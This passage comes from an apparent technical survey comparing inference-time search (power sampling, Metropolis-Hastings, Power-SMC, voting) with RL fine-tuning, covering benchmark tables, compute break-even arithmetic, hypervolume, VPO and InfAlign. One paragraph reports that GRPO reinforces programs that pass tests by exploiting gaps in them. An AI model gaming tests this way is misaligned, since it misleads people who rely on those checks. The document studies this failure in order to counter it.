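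Sampling at low temperature alone achieves 62–77% of power sampling's gain on MATH500, with almost no extra computation. On AlpacaEval, the only test here of general helpfulness, power sampling and GRPO differ by a point or less, which is roughly the sampling error for 805 prompts.

Power sampling also kept more variety than GRPO. Karan and Du counted a MATH500 problem as solved if any of several attempts was correct. As the number of attempts grew, the GRPO model's score soon stopped improving, while power sampling's score kept rising and eventually matched the base model's.

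### Harder problems

*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) tests the same sampler on three instruction-tuned models and compares it with RL that rewards correct answers. Minerva is another mathematics test, and HMMT, like AIME, is a difficult competition. At α = 1 the sampler targets the base model itself, so its accuracy should equal that of ordinary sampling.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Sampler, α = 1 | Sampler, α = 4 | RL |
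|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH500 | 58.3 | 47.7 | 65.8 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Minerva | 23.0 | 20.6 | 30.7 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH500 | 38.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Minerva | 10.8 | 9.3 | 19.3 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 29.5 | 22.4 | 27.6 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 27.6 | 16.0 | 24.4 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 | 9.4 | 5.5 | 6.9 | 16.6 |

Power sampling is competitive with RL on the 3B models. It does worse than ordinary sampling on the competition problems, where RL gains 5 to 11 points.

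At α = 1, the sampler scored below ordinary sampling on every test, by up to 12 points, and Mittal and colleagues do not explain why. Its implementation or settings seem to lower accuracy regardless of sharpening. At α = 4, the sampler scored 5.2, 8.4 and 1.4 points higher on the three competitions than it did at α = 1. The finding that it does worse than ordinary sampling may therefore be partly an artefact.

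Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They tested Qwen base models without instruction tuning and trained an RL counterpart for each with GRPO. They used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, as another baseline.

| Model and test | Greedy | Sampling, temperature 0.6 | Power sampling | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH500 | 71.8 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
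| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | 74.6 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

With power sampling, the 4B model scored 13.75% on AIME 2025, which is better than ordinary sampling but about the same as greedy decoding (13.33% in a single run). On the 90 problems of AIME 2022–2024, power sampling and ordinary sampling both scored 10.00%, and greedy decoding scored 11.11%. Power sampling also produced more AIME responses with no final answer (22.4%, up from 12.2%) and more that ended in repetition (13.1%, up from 6.7%).

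### Why the results disagree

Differences in the baseline explain some, but not most, of the disagreement. Karan and Du measure gains from sampling at temperature 1, which works poorly for mathematics problems, while Zhang and colleagues measure them from temperature 0.6. In Karan and Du's data for the Qwen models on MATH500, power sampling recovers about 86% of the RL gain over temperature 1, but 61–70% of the gain over their low-temperature results. Zhang and colleagues' three pairs of models give only 18–27%. The RL runs also differed in their training problems and starting models, and a better RL run makes power sampling look worse by comparison.

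Difficulty is the best-supported explanation for the rest. Zhang and colleagues used the same models and sampler on both benchmarks, and found gains of two to three points on MATH500 but no consistent gain on AIME. Their models had no prior instruction tuning, so it cannot explain this difference, though it might have left little to sharpen in Mittal and colleagues' Qwen3 model. When a model solves only one problem in ten, its most likely responses are probably wrong, so making them more likely won't help.

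Harder problems also require longer answers, and these experiments don't separate the effects of difficulty and length. Karan and Du limited responses to 3,072 tokens and Zhang and colleagues to 8,192. Both used 16 blocks with ten steps each, so Zhang and colleagues' blocks were longer (512 tokens rather than 192) but received no more revisions. Karan and Du note that larger blocks need more steps. Repetition may also be a problem, since a model that has begun to repeat itself usually assigns high probability to the next repetition.

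### A target that gets worse when the sampler gets better

More MH steps would not fix this, because a longer run would reveal the power distribution's strong bias toward short responses. Each additional token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one.

Suppose a model nearly always answers a problem with a full solution of several hundred tokens, which it can word in about 10²³ ways, each with a probability of 10⁻²³. Once in 100,000 requests, it writes a bare guess, always in the same few words. At α = 4, the guess has a weight of (10⁻⁵)⁴ = 10⁻²⁰, while the full solutions have a combined weight of 10²³ × (10⁻²³)⁴ = 10⁻⁶⁹. An exact sampler would therefore return the guess practically every time. At α = 1.25, it would return a full solution about three-quarters of the time.

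Two groups found this collapse by training models toward sharpened targets. Mittal and colleagues used RL with log p(y) as the reward, which pushes a model toward its most likely response. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 58.3% to 63.5% at its best checkpoint, then fell to 19.6% by the end of training. Llama-3.2-3B ended at 1.9%. In the Qwen3-4B run, the training reward kept improving while responses became shorter and accuracy fell, so the collapse came from the objective rather than from a failure to optimise it. Computing the reward over a fixed number of tokens removed the benefit of stopping early and kept Qwen2.5-3B at 60.0% to the end.

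Talwar and colleagues trained models directly toward the power distribution at α = 4. Qwen2.5-7B-Base collapsed to very short answers. The instruction-tuned version, whose training gives it a stronger tendency to write answers of reasonable length, did not collapse and reached 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA. These were the best results of any method tried on that model, so sharpening can help when the model is already well suited to the task.

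Both groups conclude that power sampling avoids the collapse because it never gets near its target. Karan and Du's results fit this, since their power samples averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for ordinary samples. The number of steps therefore works like early stopping and has to be tuned on problems with known answers. Given a good scorer, QAlign's convergence was a reason to trust longer runs, but a longer run of power sampling could eventually make the answers worse, even though the model's probabilities are exactly what the method assumes.

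### Combining power sampling with a vote

QAlign's best results came from voting over many responses, but sharpening can make a vote pick the wrong answer. Suppose three solutions that reach the correct answer each have a probability of 0.2, one wrong solution has 0.3, and the rest is spread thinly over other solutions. The correct answer leads the wrong one by 60% to 30%. Under the power distribution with α = 4, it trails by 37% to 63%, because sharpening shifts probability toward the most likely single solution, even when several less likely solutions agree on a different answer.

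Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, generated eight ordinary responses per problem from a base model and weighted each by p³, where p is the model's probability of the response, to estimate the power distribution at α = 4. In seven of nine combinations of model and test, the weighted vote scored lower than an unweighted vote. The largest drop was from 34.1% to 15.7%, below the 21.5% scored by a single response. Log-probabilities of long responses can differ by tens of nats, so one response often gets nearly all the weight and the vote simply selects the most likely response.

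Samples from an actual MH chain may work better. In Mittal and colleagues' experiments, voting over 16 of them instead of over ordinary samples raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on MATH500 from 66.3% to 71.1%, but lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 37.8% to 34.4%.

### Faster samplers

Power-SMC replaces the single chain with sequential Monte Carlo over 64 candidates. It draws each candidate's next token at temperature 1/α, then multiplies the candidate's weight by z, the factor that temperature sampling omits. It duplicates and drops candidates only when a few hold most of the weight, and at the end it returns one at random with probability proportional to its weight. Azizi and colleagues prove that sampling at temperature 1/α is the only proposal without lookahead that makes each weight update independent of the token drawn. They raise α gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens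 so that early differences do not eliminate most candidates.

*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) looks ahead instead. It samples several continuations of each candidate block and uses them to estimate how much probability the power distribution gives to everything that could follow. The table compares accuracy on MATH500 as reported by Azizi and colleagues.

| Model | Low temperature | MH | *Scalable Power Sampling* | Power-SMC |
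|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.8 | 70.6 | 70.8 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 69.0 | 74.8 | 75.8 | 76.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 47.8 | 50.8 | – | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.0 | 76.2 | – | 77.8 |

These samplers improve on MH mainly by cutting the waiting time. Across four benchmarks, Power-SMC took 0.8 to 3.3 times as long as ordinary generation, while MH took 10 to 43 times as long. *Scalable Power Sampling* reports 2.5 to 3.5 times. Differences of one or two points on 500 problems are too small to show that either method is more accurate than MH. Power-SMC's gains on GSM8K are larger, up to 6.1 points. It still has to generate 64 candidates instead of one, so it saves less time on a busy server.

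On the programming benchmark HumanEval, Power-SMC scores 78.1% with Qwen2.5-7B, against 56.1% for GRPO. Much of this 22-point lead probably reflects differences in how the test was run. Ordinary sampling from the same base model scores 64.0% in this paper but only 32.9% in Karan and Du's, and its GRPO figure is identical to theirs.

Talwar and colleagues doubt that the power distribution explains these samplers' accuracy. In their run of Power-SMC, the weights became so uneven within 64 tokens that the effective sample size of the 64 candidates fell to about eight, and the final candidates came from only six distinct openings. They replaced the weighting with a cruder rule that generates 16 responses at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most likely and copies them. On MATH500, this rule scored 70.0%, 76.9% and 45.6% with three models, compared with 70.6%, 76.9% and 46.6%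 for Power-SMC. On GPQA, it scored 1.5 to 3.2 points lower than Power-SMC, but Power-SMC did no better there than ordinary best-of-16, which kept the response with the highest average log-probability per token.

Another way to save computation is to revise only where the model faces a real choice. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) on cutting responses at these decision points, and tested a related idea. They used a small classifier to choose where MH could act, based on the entropy of the next-token distribution and other signs of uncertainty. On 120 AIME problems, accuracy was 9.8%, against 10.0% for ordinary sampling, and the method solved 24% of problems within 16 attempts, against 30%. Better cuts may save steps, but they didn't make sharpening useful on these problems.

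### Does RL only sharpen the base model?

Power sampling became prominent partly because of a debate about RL. On one view, RL mostly concentrates probability on solutions the base model already favours. Consistent with this, Karan and Du found that GRPO's responses cluster where the base model's likelihood is highest. If RL did nothing else, sampling from a sharpened distribution should recover the whole gain.

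Mittal and colleagues tested this by keeping the training procedure fixed and changing only the reward. On AIME 2024, rewarding likelihood raised Qwen3-4B from 29.5% to 35.4% at its best checkpoint, before the collapse. Rewarding correct answers raised it to 43.4%. Sharpening therefore helped on hard problems, but its gain was less than half that of the task reward, and picking the best checkpoint still required known answers.

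Zhang and colleagues tested whether individual tokens explain the rest of the gain. They generated each response with Qwen3-4B-Base, but inserted the RL model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised accuracy on the 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the RL model's 19.3%. Starting responses with "Alright", the RL model's usual opening, accounted for 3.2 points of the increase. With that opening, inserting the base model's own most likely token at the points of disagreement raised accuracy to only 14.7%.

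Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing different tokens, rather than from choosing the base model's most likely tokens more consistently. This explains why a method guided only by the base model's likelihood falls short on these problems. It does not prove that RL created new abilities, since the base model could in principle have produced all of those tokens.

### Adding the objectives back

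A more basic limitation is that power sampling can't adjust to which objectives a user cares about. Its only setting, α, controls how strongly it favours likely responses. For the blocked-drain question at α = 4, it returns A, the advice to call a plumber, 88% of the time, whether the user cares mainly about safety or wants instructions.

Expressing a trade-off requires a reward, and the natural combined target is

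t(y) ∝ p(y)^α · exp(r(y)/β)

This is the ordinary tilted distribution with r(y) + β(α − 1)·log p(y) in place of r(y). Sharpening therefore adds an unlisted objective that favours short, conventional text. At α = 4, a response that is 10 nats less likely than another needs a reward 30β higher to offset the added term. The table shows the effect at β = 1, with the helpfulness weight listed first.

| Response | 0.6/0.4, α = 1 | 0.6/0.4, α = 4 | 0.3/0.7, α = 4 |
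|---|---|---|---|
| A: call a plumber | 46.7% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| B: drain cleaner, short warning | 34.3% | 13.6% | 8.0% |
| C: strong acid, no warnings | 12.7% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| D: whatever is under the sink | 6.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Sharpening suppresses the acid instructions here only because the base model rarely writes them, and it would suppress an equally rare excellent answer just as strongly. It also makes the weights on the objectives less effective. With all the weight on helpfulness, C's share falls from 41% at α = 1 to 0.15% at α = 4.

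Metropolis-Hastings can sample from the combined target. If the base model proposes new endings at temperature 1, the QAlign acceptance ratio is multiplied by the ratio of the new ending's probability to the old one's, raised to the power α − 1. Computing this extra factor requires token probabilities, so an API that returns only text is no longer enough.

Mittal and colleagues trained models toward this combined target with a reward for correct answers. At α = 4, Qwen2.5-3B scored 19.8% on MATH500 after training without the reward, 19.4% with β = 0.01 and 65.6% with β = 0.0001. Only a very strong reward prevented the collapse. On the competition problems with β = 0.0001, values of α above 1 sometimes helped slightly and sometimes hurt.

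A developer with usable scorers should therefore start from α = 1 and raise it only if held-out judgements improve. Yang and colleagues include likelihood more safely by replacing each response's log-probability with its rank among the responses to the same prompt, and capping the bonus at the 75th percentile. In their voting experiments, this beat equal weights in five of nine cases and never lost by more than about one point. Ranks also always run from 0 to 1, so a developer can weigh them against helpfulness or safety without long responses distorting the balance.

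## Choosing search, RL or both at a given cost

A comparison of RL and search will favour one method unless it counts the computation used both for training and for each request. Faria and Smith's plots of accuracy against computation, for example, leave out the DPO training run.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

A comparison of search and RL should use the same base model and scorers for both, and a judge that neither method used should rate the responses. The compute counted for search should include generating every candidate and every call to a scorer. Training should count towards RL's compute, divided among all the prompts the model will answer.

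The limit on response length can change how much RL appears to help. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released RL models with the models they started from. On problems where RL had helped at a limit of 4,000 tokens, the RL models scored 0.68 and the starting models 0.44. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 0.80. They could already solve many of these problems but had run out of tokens at the lower limit. Yang therefore recommends comparing the two at or above the length limit used in RL training. If a product has a tighter limit, though, finishing within it is a real advantage, and the test should use the product's limit.

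With several objectives, the comparison should also cover a range of weightings, because a method that performs best at equal weights can still be useless to someone who cares mainly about safety.

### Hypervolume

Hypervolume summarises a Pareto front in one number. With two objectives, the average scores for each weighting are the coordinates of a point, and each point forms a rectangle with a fixed reference point at the opposite corner. The hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. With three objectives, the rectangles become boxes and the area becomes a volume.

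Suppose search with a frozen model gives average helpfulness and safety scores of (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1) at three weightings, and a single RL model scores (2.4, 2.4). From a reference point of (0, 0), the search outcomes cover three strips, each one unit wide, with heights of 3, 2 and 1, so their hypervolume is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6.

| Reference point | Search, three weightings | One RL model |
|---|---|---|
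| (0, 0) | 6 | 5.76 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.96 |

The RL model is clearly better than search at the middle weighting, but search has the larger hypervolume when the reference point is (0, 0) because it also serves users with stronger preferences. When the reference point is (1, 1), the RL model has the larger hypervolume because the two extreme outcomes no longer cover any area.

Researchers choose the reference point for hypervolume in different ways. *Which Preferences to Train On?* places it slightly below the worst score that any method gets on each objective, so adding one bad method to the comparison changes every other method's hypervolume. *APEX* (2026), a paper on models that handle images and text, uses the base model's scores for its main comparison, so an outcome that falls below the base model on any objective adds nothing to the hypervolume. A published hypervolume is hard to interpret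 without its reference point and a plot of the Pareto front.

### A good response in the pool may not be the one returned

Many comparisons of search and RL report pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. This measures what a perfect selector could achieve. If each attempt succeeds 10% of the time, pass@16 is 81%, but a user who receives one of the 16 attempts at random gets a correct answer only 10% of the time.

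Real selectors fall between these extremes. In Faria and Smith's test on MATH500, best-of-n was right on only 31.6% of problems. A weighted vote was right on 53.0%, so the pool must have contained a correct solution to at least that share of problems.

Even automated tests can be a poor way to select outputs. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, checked programs written by Qwen3-4B that had passed the public tests, and found that 20.7% were wrong on the CodeContests benchmark and 64.5% on TACO.

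Best@k, the highest score among k responses, is the equivalent of pass@k for graded scores. If the same scorer selects the response and measures its quality, using best@k means assuming the scorer is never wrong.

### How many prompts pay for a training run

Faria and Smith estimate that DPO training on 271,000 preference pairs took about 1.75 × 10¹⁹ operations for their 8-billion-parameter model. A model with P parameters needs roughly 2P operations for each token it reads or writes, so theirs needs about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations per token and about 8 × 10¹² to write a 500-token response.

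Best-of-64 with a frozen model of the same size and an 8-billion-parameter scorer takes

64 × 8 × 10¹² to generate the responses + 64 × 8 × 10¹² to score them ≈ 1.02 × 10¹⁵

The trained model still has to write one response, so training saves slightly less than this on each prompt. It pays for itself after

1.75 × 10¹⁹ / 1.016 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 17,000 prompts

A service with a million requests a day breaks even in 25 minutes, while an internal tool with 100 a day takes almost six months. The break-even point depends heavily on the search budget and the scorers.

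| Change | Prompts to break even |
|---|---|
| Best-of-4 instead of best-of-64 | 310,000 |
| Best-of-1,024 instead of best-of-64 | 1,100 |
| A checking program with negligible cost as the scorer | 35,000 |
| Three 8B scorers, one per objective | 8,600 |
| Eleven training runs, one per weighting | 190,000 |

The calculation assumes that one response from the trained model is as good as the best of 64 from the frozen one, which a developer has to test. If the trained model also needs many samples, the saving can disappear. In Faria and Smith's comparison, the DPO model generated 1,024 responses per question, which takes about 8.2 × 10¹⁵ operations at 500 tokens each. A QAlign chain of the same length generates about half as many new tokens but also has to score them, so it uses the same total. Training then saves no computation on any question, and only better answers could justify it.

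The calculation also leaves out several costs:

- **Data and scorer training.** DPO and a learned scorer both need preference pairs, so that cost largely cancels. Training an 8B scorer on the same pairs would take about three quarters of the computation of the DPO run. If only search needs the scorer, the break-even point falls to about 4,300 prompts. PPO and GRPO with a learned reward need the scorer too, so for them this cost also cancels.
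- **Generation during RL.** DPO learns from existing responses, but RL has to write new ones. A run with 100,000 prompts and eight 500-token responses to each produces 400 million tokens. Generating them, scoring them and computing their base-model probabilities takes about 2P operations per token each, and updating the weights takes about 6P. The total is 3.8 × 10¹⁹, which raises the break-even point to 38,000 prompts. Failed and exploratory runs raise it further.
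- **New weights.** Each retraining for a new trade-off has to earn back its cost again. A company that changes its weights every month needs at least 17,000 prompts a month for training to use less computation.
- **Latency.** Waiting time doesn't change the number of operations, but it can rule out a long Metropolis–Hastings chain for a chat product at any volume.

A developer who starts with search can later use distillation to reduce the cost per request.

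### How many base-model samples match an RL model

In *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much search a base model needs to match its RL-trained version. They used pairs of models from SimpleRL-Zoo, a public collection of many base models trained with the same RL recipe. They tried sampling at different temperatures, tree search, resampling and other methods, and compared pass@k with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 responses per problem.

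The base and RL versions of Qwen2.5-7B were first compared on MATH500 using the same sampling method and budget, for each of 24 methods. The base model never matched the RL model at budgets of one, two or four. It matched it with two of the 24 methods at a budget of eight, and with 13 at a budget of 16. A second comparison kept the RL model on its default method and let the base model use any method. At every budget, the RL model's score fell within the range of the base model's scores.

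They summarise such results with the rule

N_base ≈ α · N_RL^β

where N_RL is the RL model's number of samples and N_base is the number the base model needs for the same pass@k. (This β is unrelated to the one in the tilted distribution.) The factor α differs between models. The exponent β is 0.6 for MATH500, 1 for the science questions of GPQA and the instruction-following test IFEval, and 0 for AIME.

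If α is 2, the base model always needs twice as many samples as the RL model on GPQA. On MATH500, it needs two samples to match one from the RL model, but only about 11 to match 16. Whenever β is below 1, the base model eventually catches up at equal sample budgets, which happens at about six samples on MATH500. The rule also determines the base model's decoding settings, so better settings may explain part of this catching up.

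For Qwen2.5-7B, the rule's predictions missed the RL model's pass@k by 3.4 percentage points on average, ranging from 1.1 on MATH500 to 6.8 on GPQA. On four benchmarks not used in the fitting, the average error across seven models was 5.0 points. A baseline built on the base model's greedy decoding did about as well as the rule. Its error on the original four benchmarks was 3.7 points, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the two.

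The rule fails in several cases. When the fitted settings were not adjusted for the model, the error was 11.0 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 10.2 for Llama-3.1-8B. Adjusting α for each model reduced the Llama error to 3.7. When Sun and colleagues extended the budgets to 64 samples, and to 256 on AIME, the AIME error rose to 12.5 points because the rule always assigns two samples to the base model there. The AIME exponent is also uncertain, since 0.6 fitted about as well as 0.

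The study therefore supports only the conclusion that, with this recipe and small budgets, moderate extra sampling gives the base model a pool of answers about as good as the RL model's. Finding the right answer in that pool still requires a selector.

### Problems that RL solves and the base model does not

If RL only made existing solutions more frequent, a large enough search could always replace it. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a clear example of this effect. RL fixed 29 grade-school problems that the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had got wrong with greedy decoding. On these problems, a single sample from the base model was right 23.5% of the time, and 64 samples per problem were enough to solve all 29.

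*ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and others, makes the opposite claim. As Sun and colleagues summarise it, a model trained with prolonged RL solved tasks that the base model failed even when sampled many times. Sun and colleagues did not test training runs that long.

Yang's comparison included ProRL v2, a successor to ProRL. Yang split each model's improvement into finishing more answers within the token limit, getting more of the finished answers right, and "reach". Reach is the RL model's score on problems where the starting model finished eight attempts and got all of them wrong, minus the starting model's score on problems where the RL model finished eight attempts and got all of them wrong. The subtraction is needed because a model can fail a solvable problem eight times by chance. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four mathematics and physics test sets. At its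 own training limit, ProRL v2's gain on physics came entirely from finishing more answers.

The strict definition of reach excludes problems where any of the eight attempts ran out of tokens. Counting those as unsolved would raise ProRL v2's reach to 6.7 points. Yang also studied only starting models that already reasoned at length, so RL may have had less to add.

RL made a larger difference in *AuXSpec* (2026), which trains a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of what programs should do. With 256 attempts per problem, the RL model solved 96.3% of the problems and its starting model solved 85.7%. The RL model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. With eight attempts per problem, the RL model solved 88.2%, more than the starting model solved with 256.

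Xu and colleagues got a similar result by changing what RL learns from. In their setting, a failed test proves that a program is wrong, but a wrong program can still pass. Ordinary GRPO reinforces every program that passes, including those that exploit gaps in the tests. Their method, Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO), only makes failed responses less likely, without directly reinforcing any response.

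Two safeguards keep the model from drifting. The first weakens the push against a failed response as that response becomes less likely under the trained model than under the original. The second multiplies the push by the share of responses in the same group that passed. If 4 of 16 responses pass, the push on each failure has a quarter of its full strength. If none pass, training ignores the group because it contains no better response to move toward.

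The table gives pass@k in percent for Qwen3-4B, judged by full correctness.

| Benchmark and model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, base | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
| CodeContests, GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| CodeContests, NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, base | 26.0 | 34.4 | 42.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, GRPO | 29.4 | 36.2 | 41.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, NOPO | 25.3 | 39.6 | 50.9 |

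GRPO is best for a single response but ends slightly below the base model at 512 attempts. NOPO hardly changes single-response accuracy and adds 9 to 16 points at 512 attempts. The gain also extends beyond the training problems, since training with NOPO on CodeContests raised pass@16 on LiveCodeBench from 34.4% to 40.6%. But reaching the pass@k score requires a selector that always picks a correct attempt when there is one, and NOPO is meant for tasks that have no such selector. A user with only the public tests would get less than these figures suggest.

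None of these experiments can prove that the base model gives a solution zero probability. If it produces a solution once in 1,000 attempts on average, 256 attempts will miss it 77% of the time. For a developer with a budget of 64 attempts, RL that raises the probability of such a solution to one in ten is as useful as RL that makes an impossible solution equally likely. The developer needs to know whether the base model finds enough good responses within the budget. The evidence suggests that it often does on standard mathematics problems and that some RL methods help a lot where it doesn't.

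### Whether search still helps after RL

Search after RL takes little extra computation. In the break-even example, best-of-4 with the trained model takes 6.4 × 10¹³ operations per prompt, a sixteenth of what best-of-64 takes. Adding this search raises the break-even point against best-of-64 with the frozen model only from about 17,000 to 18,000 prompts. Its value depends on whether the four responses differ in useful ways, and RL tends to make them more alike.

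One reason is that RL can only reinforce methods that appear in its samples. Suppose 30% of a model's responses use one correct method and 3% use another. In groups of 16 responses, the first method is almost always present, but the second is missing from 61% of groups. Training on those groups makes the first method more likely, which leaves less probability for other methods, so the second appears less often in later groups.

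With graded rewards, even perfect RL narrows the range of responses if β is small. In the blocked-drain example, with weights of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on safety, the tilted distribution at β = 0.1 assigns a probability of 99.75% to response C (the acid instructions) and about 0.045% to response A (the advice to call a plumber). Only about 3% of pools of 64 responses would contain A, so a user who cares mostly about safety would gain almost nothing from re-ranking such a pool, even though half of the base model's responses are A.

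Other stages of training besides RL also reduce variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traced diversity through several stages and found that two versions of a model lost it at different points. On one creative-writing test, the base model's stories were about as varied as 6.9 distinct types, and the finished models' stories about as varied as 2.6. Judges still preferred the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time. The finished models are therefore better for someone who wants one story, but a search among their stories has less variety to choose from.

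### Training a model to cover the trade-offs

Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Policy Optimization*, train a model to produce a varied pool on purpose. Their method, VPO, keeps the objectives separate during RL. The model writes three answers one after another in a single output, so each answer can differ from the ones before it. VPO then draws many random weightings, finds the best of the three answers for each weighting, and averages those best scores:

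R(S) = the average over random weights w of max over y in S of [w₁r₁(y) + w₂r₂(y) + …]

GRPO uses this number as the reward for the whole output.

The drain question shows what the reward encourages. Suppose the weight on helpfulness, w, is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Response A scores 2(1 − w), response B (the drain cleaner with a short warning) scores 1, and response C scores 3w.

| Set of answers | Average best score |
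|---|---|
| A only | 1.00 |
| B only | 1.00 |
| C only | 1.50 |
| B and C | 1.67 |
| A and C | 1.90 |
| A, B and C | 1.90 |

Adding A to a set that already contains C increases the reward, but repeating C does not. Adding B to A and C doesn't increase it either, because B never has the highest weighted sum. VPO therefore rewards a model for producing both extremes, but not for adding the compromise. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues acknowledge that their method considers only weighted sums.

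VPO was tested on four tasks with four or five rewards each. The table gives the best combined score among 3 responses and among 30. "Max@k" is RL that rewards the best of several separate responses, scored with one fixed weighting of the rewards.

| Task | Frozen base model | GRPO | Max@k | VPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions over several documents | 0.310 → 0.423 | 0.711 → 0.728 | 0.757 → 0.802 | 0.742 → 0.832 |
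| Mazes | 0.341 → 0.714 | 0.432 → 0.432 | 0.526 → 0.577 | 0.512 → 0.593 |
| Chains of linked facts | 0.081 → 0.153 | 0.212 → 0.236 | 0.206 → 0.237 | 0.213 → 0.279 |
| Software tool calls | 0.112 → 0.123 | 0.921 → 0.925 | 0.940 → 0.954 | 0.897 → 0.952 |

Sampling more responses hardly helps a model trained with GRPO. On the mazes it doesn't help at all, because the model's responses to each maze earned nearly identical rewards. Models trained with VPO gain more from extra samples and are ahead of GRPO on all four tasks at 30 responses, although max@k training does as well as VPO on tool calls.

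On the mazes, the frozen base model overtook GRPO with five responses and beat every trained model with 30, but on the other three tasks it stayed far behind even with 30. A developer can find out which case applies by running best-of-n with a large n on the base model before paying for training.

VPO scores three answers per output during training, so its advantage could come from the extra feedback. On the document questions, GRPO with three times as many outputs scored 0.763 for the best of three, compared with 0.779 for VPO. This lead of 0.016 is small, since GRPO's own result differed by 0.03 between two sets of runs. The usual alternative, a model conditioned on the weights, learned to ignore them on the mazes and scored only 0.205.

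VPO gives up some single-response quality. On LiveCodeBench, GRPO had the higher pass@1, but VPO overtook it as k grew. In an evolutionary search on 32 hard problems, VPO kept solving new ones across 200 rounds, while GRPO levelled off early. VPO did not help on general chat data, where the five scored objectives nearly always agreed and left few trade-offs to cover.

*Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Takeshita, Uebayashi et al., 2026) instead uses hypervolume as the training reward, for circuit design. The model receives the circuits it has already produced, with their power use, delay and area, and writes another. The reward for a working circuit is one point plus the hypervolume it adds to the set. This reward can favour compromises that VPO ignores. In the drain example, adding B to A and C increases the hypervolume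 by 1.

They measured hypervolume as a share of the best front that all the tested models found together. After ten circuits per problem, the results were:

| Starting model | No further training | RL on one combined reward | RL on added hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriReason-3B | 19.1% | 18.0% | 32.4% |
| CodeV-R1-Distil-7B | 38.4% | 37.8% | 43.2% |

RL on a single combined reward produced a slightly worse Pareto front than no further training. When Takeshita and colleagues kept the step-by-step procedure but used an ordinary reward, the model often resubmitted the same circuit. The hypervolume training used only 78 problems and the test only 45.

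### Training for the best or worst of n

*InfAlign* trains for a known search procedure more simply, by changing only the reward in RL. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) prove that for any way of producing the final response, there is a transformed reward that makes ordinary RL with a KL penalty optimal when responses are produced that way. The objective is the win rate against the base model when both models use the same procedure.

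Their practical version has three steps:

1. Generate 100 base-model responses to each training prompt, and replace a new response's score with u, the share of these responses that it beats.
2. Transform u to suit the search procedure. For best-of-4, use e^(10u).
3. Run PPO on the transformed reward.

With the transformation for best-of-4, moving a response from the 80th to the 90th percentile increases its reward 20 times as much as moving it from the 50th to the 60th. This suits best-of-4 because the selector discards mediocre responses, so training should make excellent ones more common.

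For safety, the worst of n responses can matter instead, because an attacker may repeat a harmful request until one response complies. The reward −e^(−10u) increases most when the worst responses improve. Moving a response from the 10th to the 20th percentile increases the reward 20 times as much as moving it from the 40th to the 50th.

Balashankar and colleagues ran their experiments on a small version of PaLM 2 and used a larger version as a separate judge. Compared with the best existing methods, they raised the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3% on helpfulness and up to 8% on summarisation, and the worst-of-4 win rate on harmlessness by up to 5%. The judge agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time. The best-of-4 transformation also beat the existing methods when the search used 2 or 32 responses, so a developer does not have to choose the exact number of responses before training.

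Percentiles also put different objectives on a common scale, so a developer could in principle combine a best-of-n reward for helpfulness with a worst-of-n reward for safety. Balashankar and colleagues trained for each objective separately, and the proof covers only one reward, so the combination remains untested.

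## Training the model on its own search results

InfAlign and VPO prepare a model for a search that still runs on every request. A developer can instead run the search only on training prompts and teach the model to produce in one attempt what the search would have returned. This is a form of distillation, and the trained model is called the student. The student answers with one sample, so serving it takes no more computation than serving the original model.

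Distillation also removes the delay caused by best-of-n, which has to finish every candidate before choosing one. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) applies distillation to a spoken dialogue system. With best-of-n, the system could not begin speaking while the model was still writing.

### The training cycle

The procedure has five steps:

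1. Run the search on many training prompts and save all the candidates with their scores.
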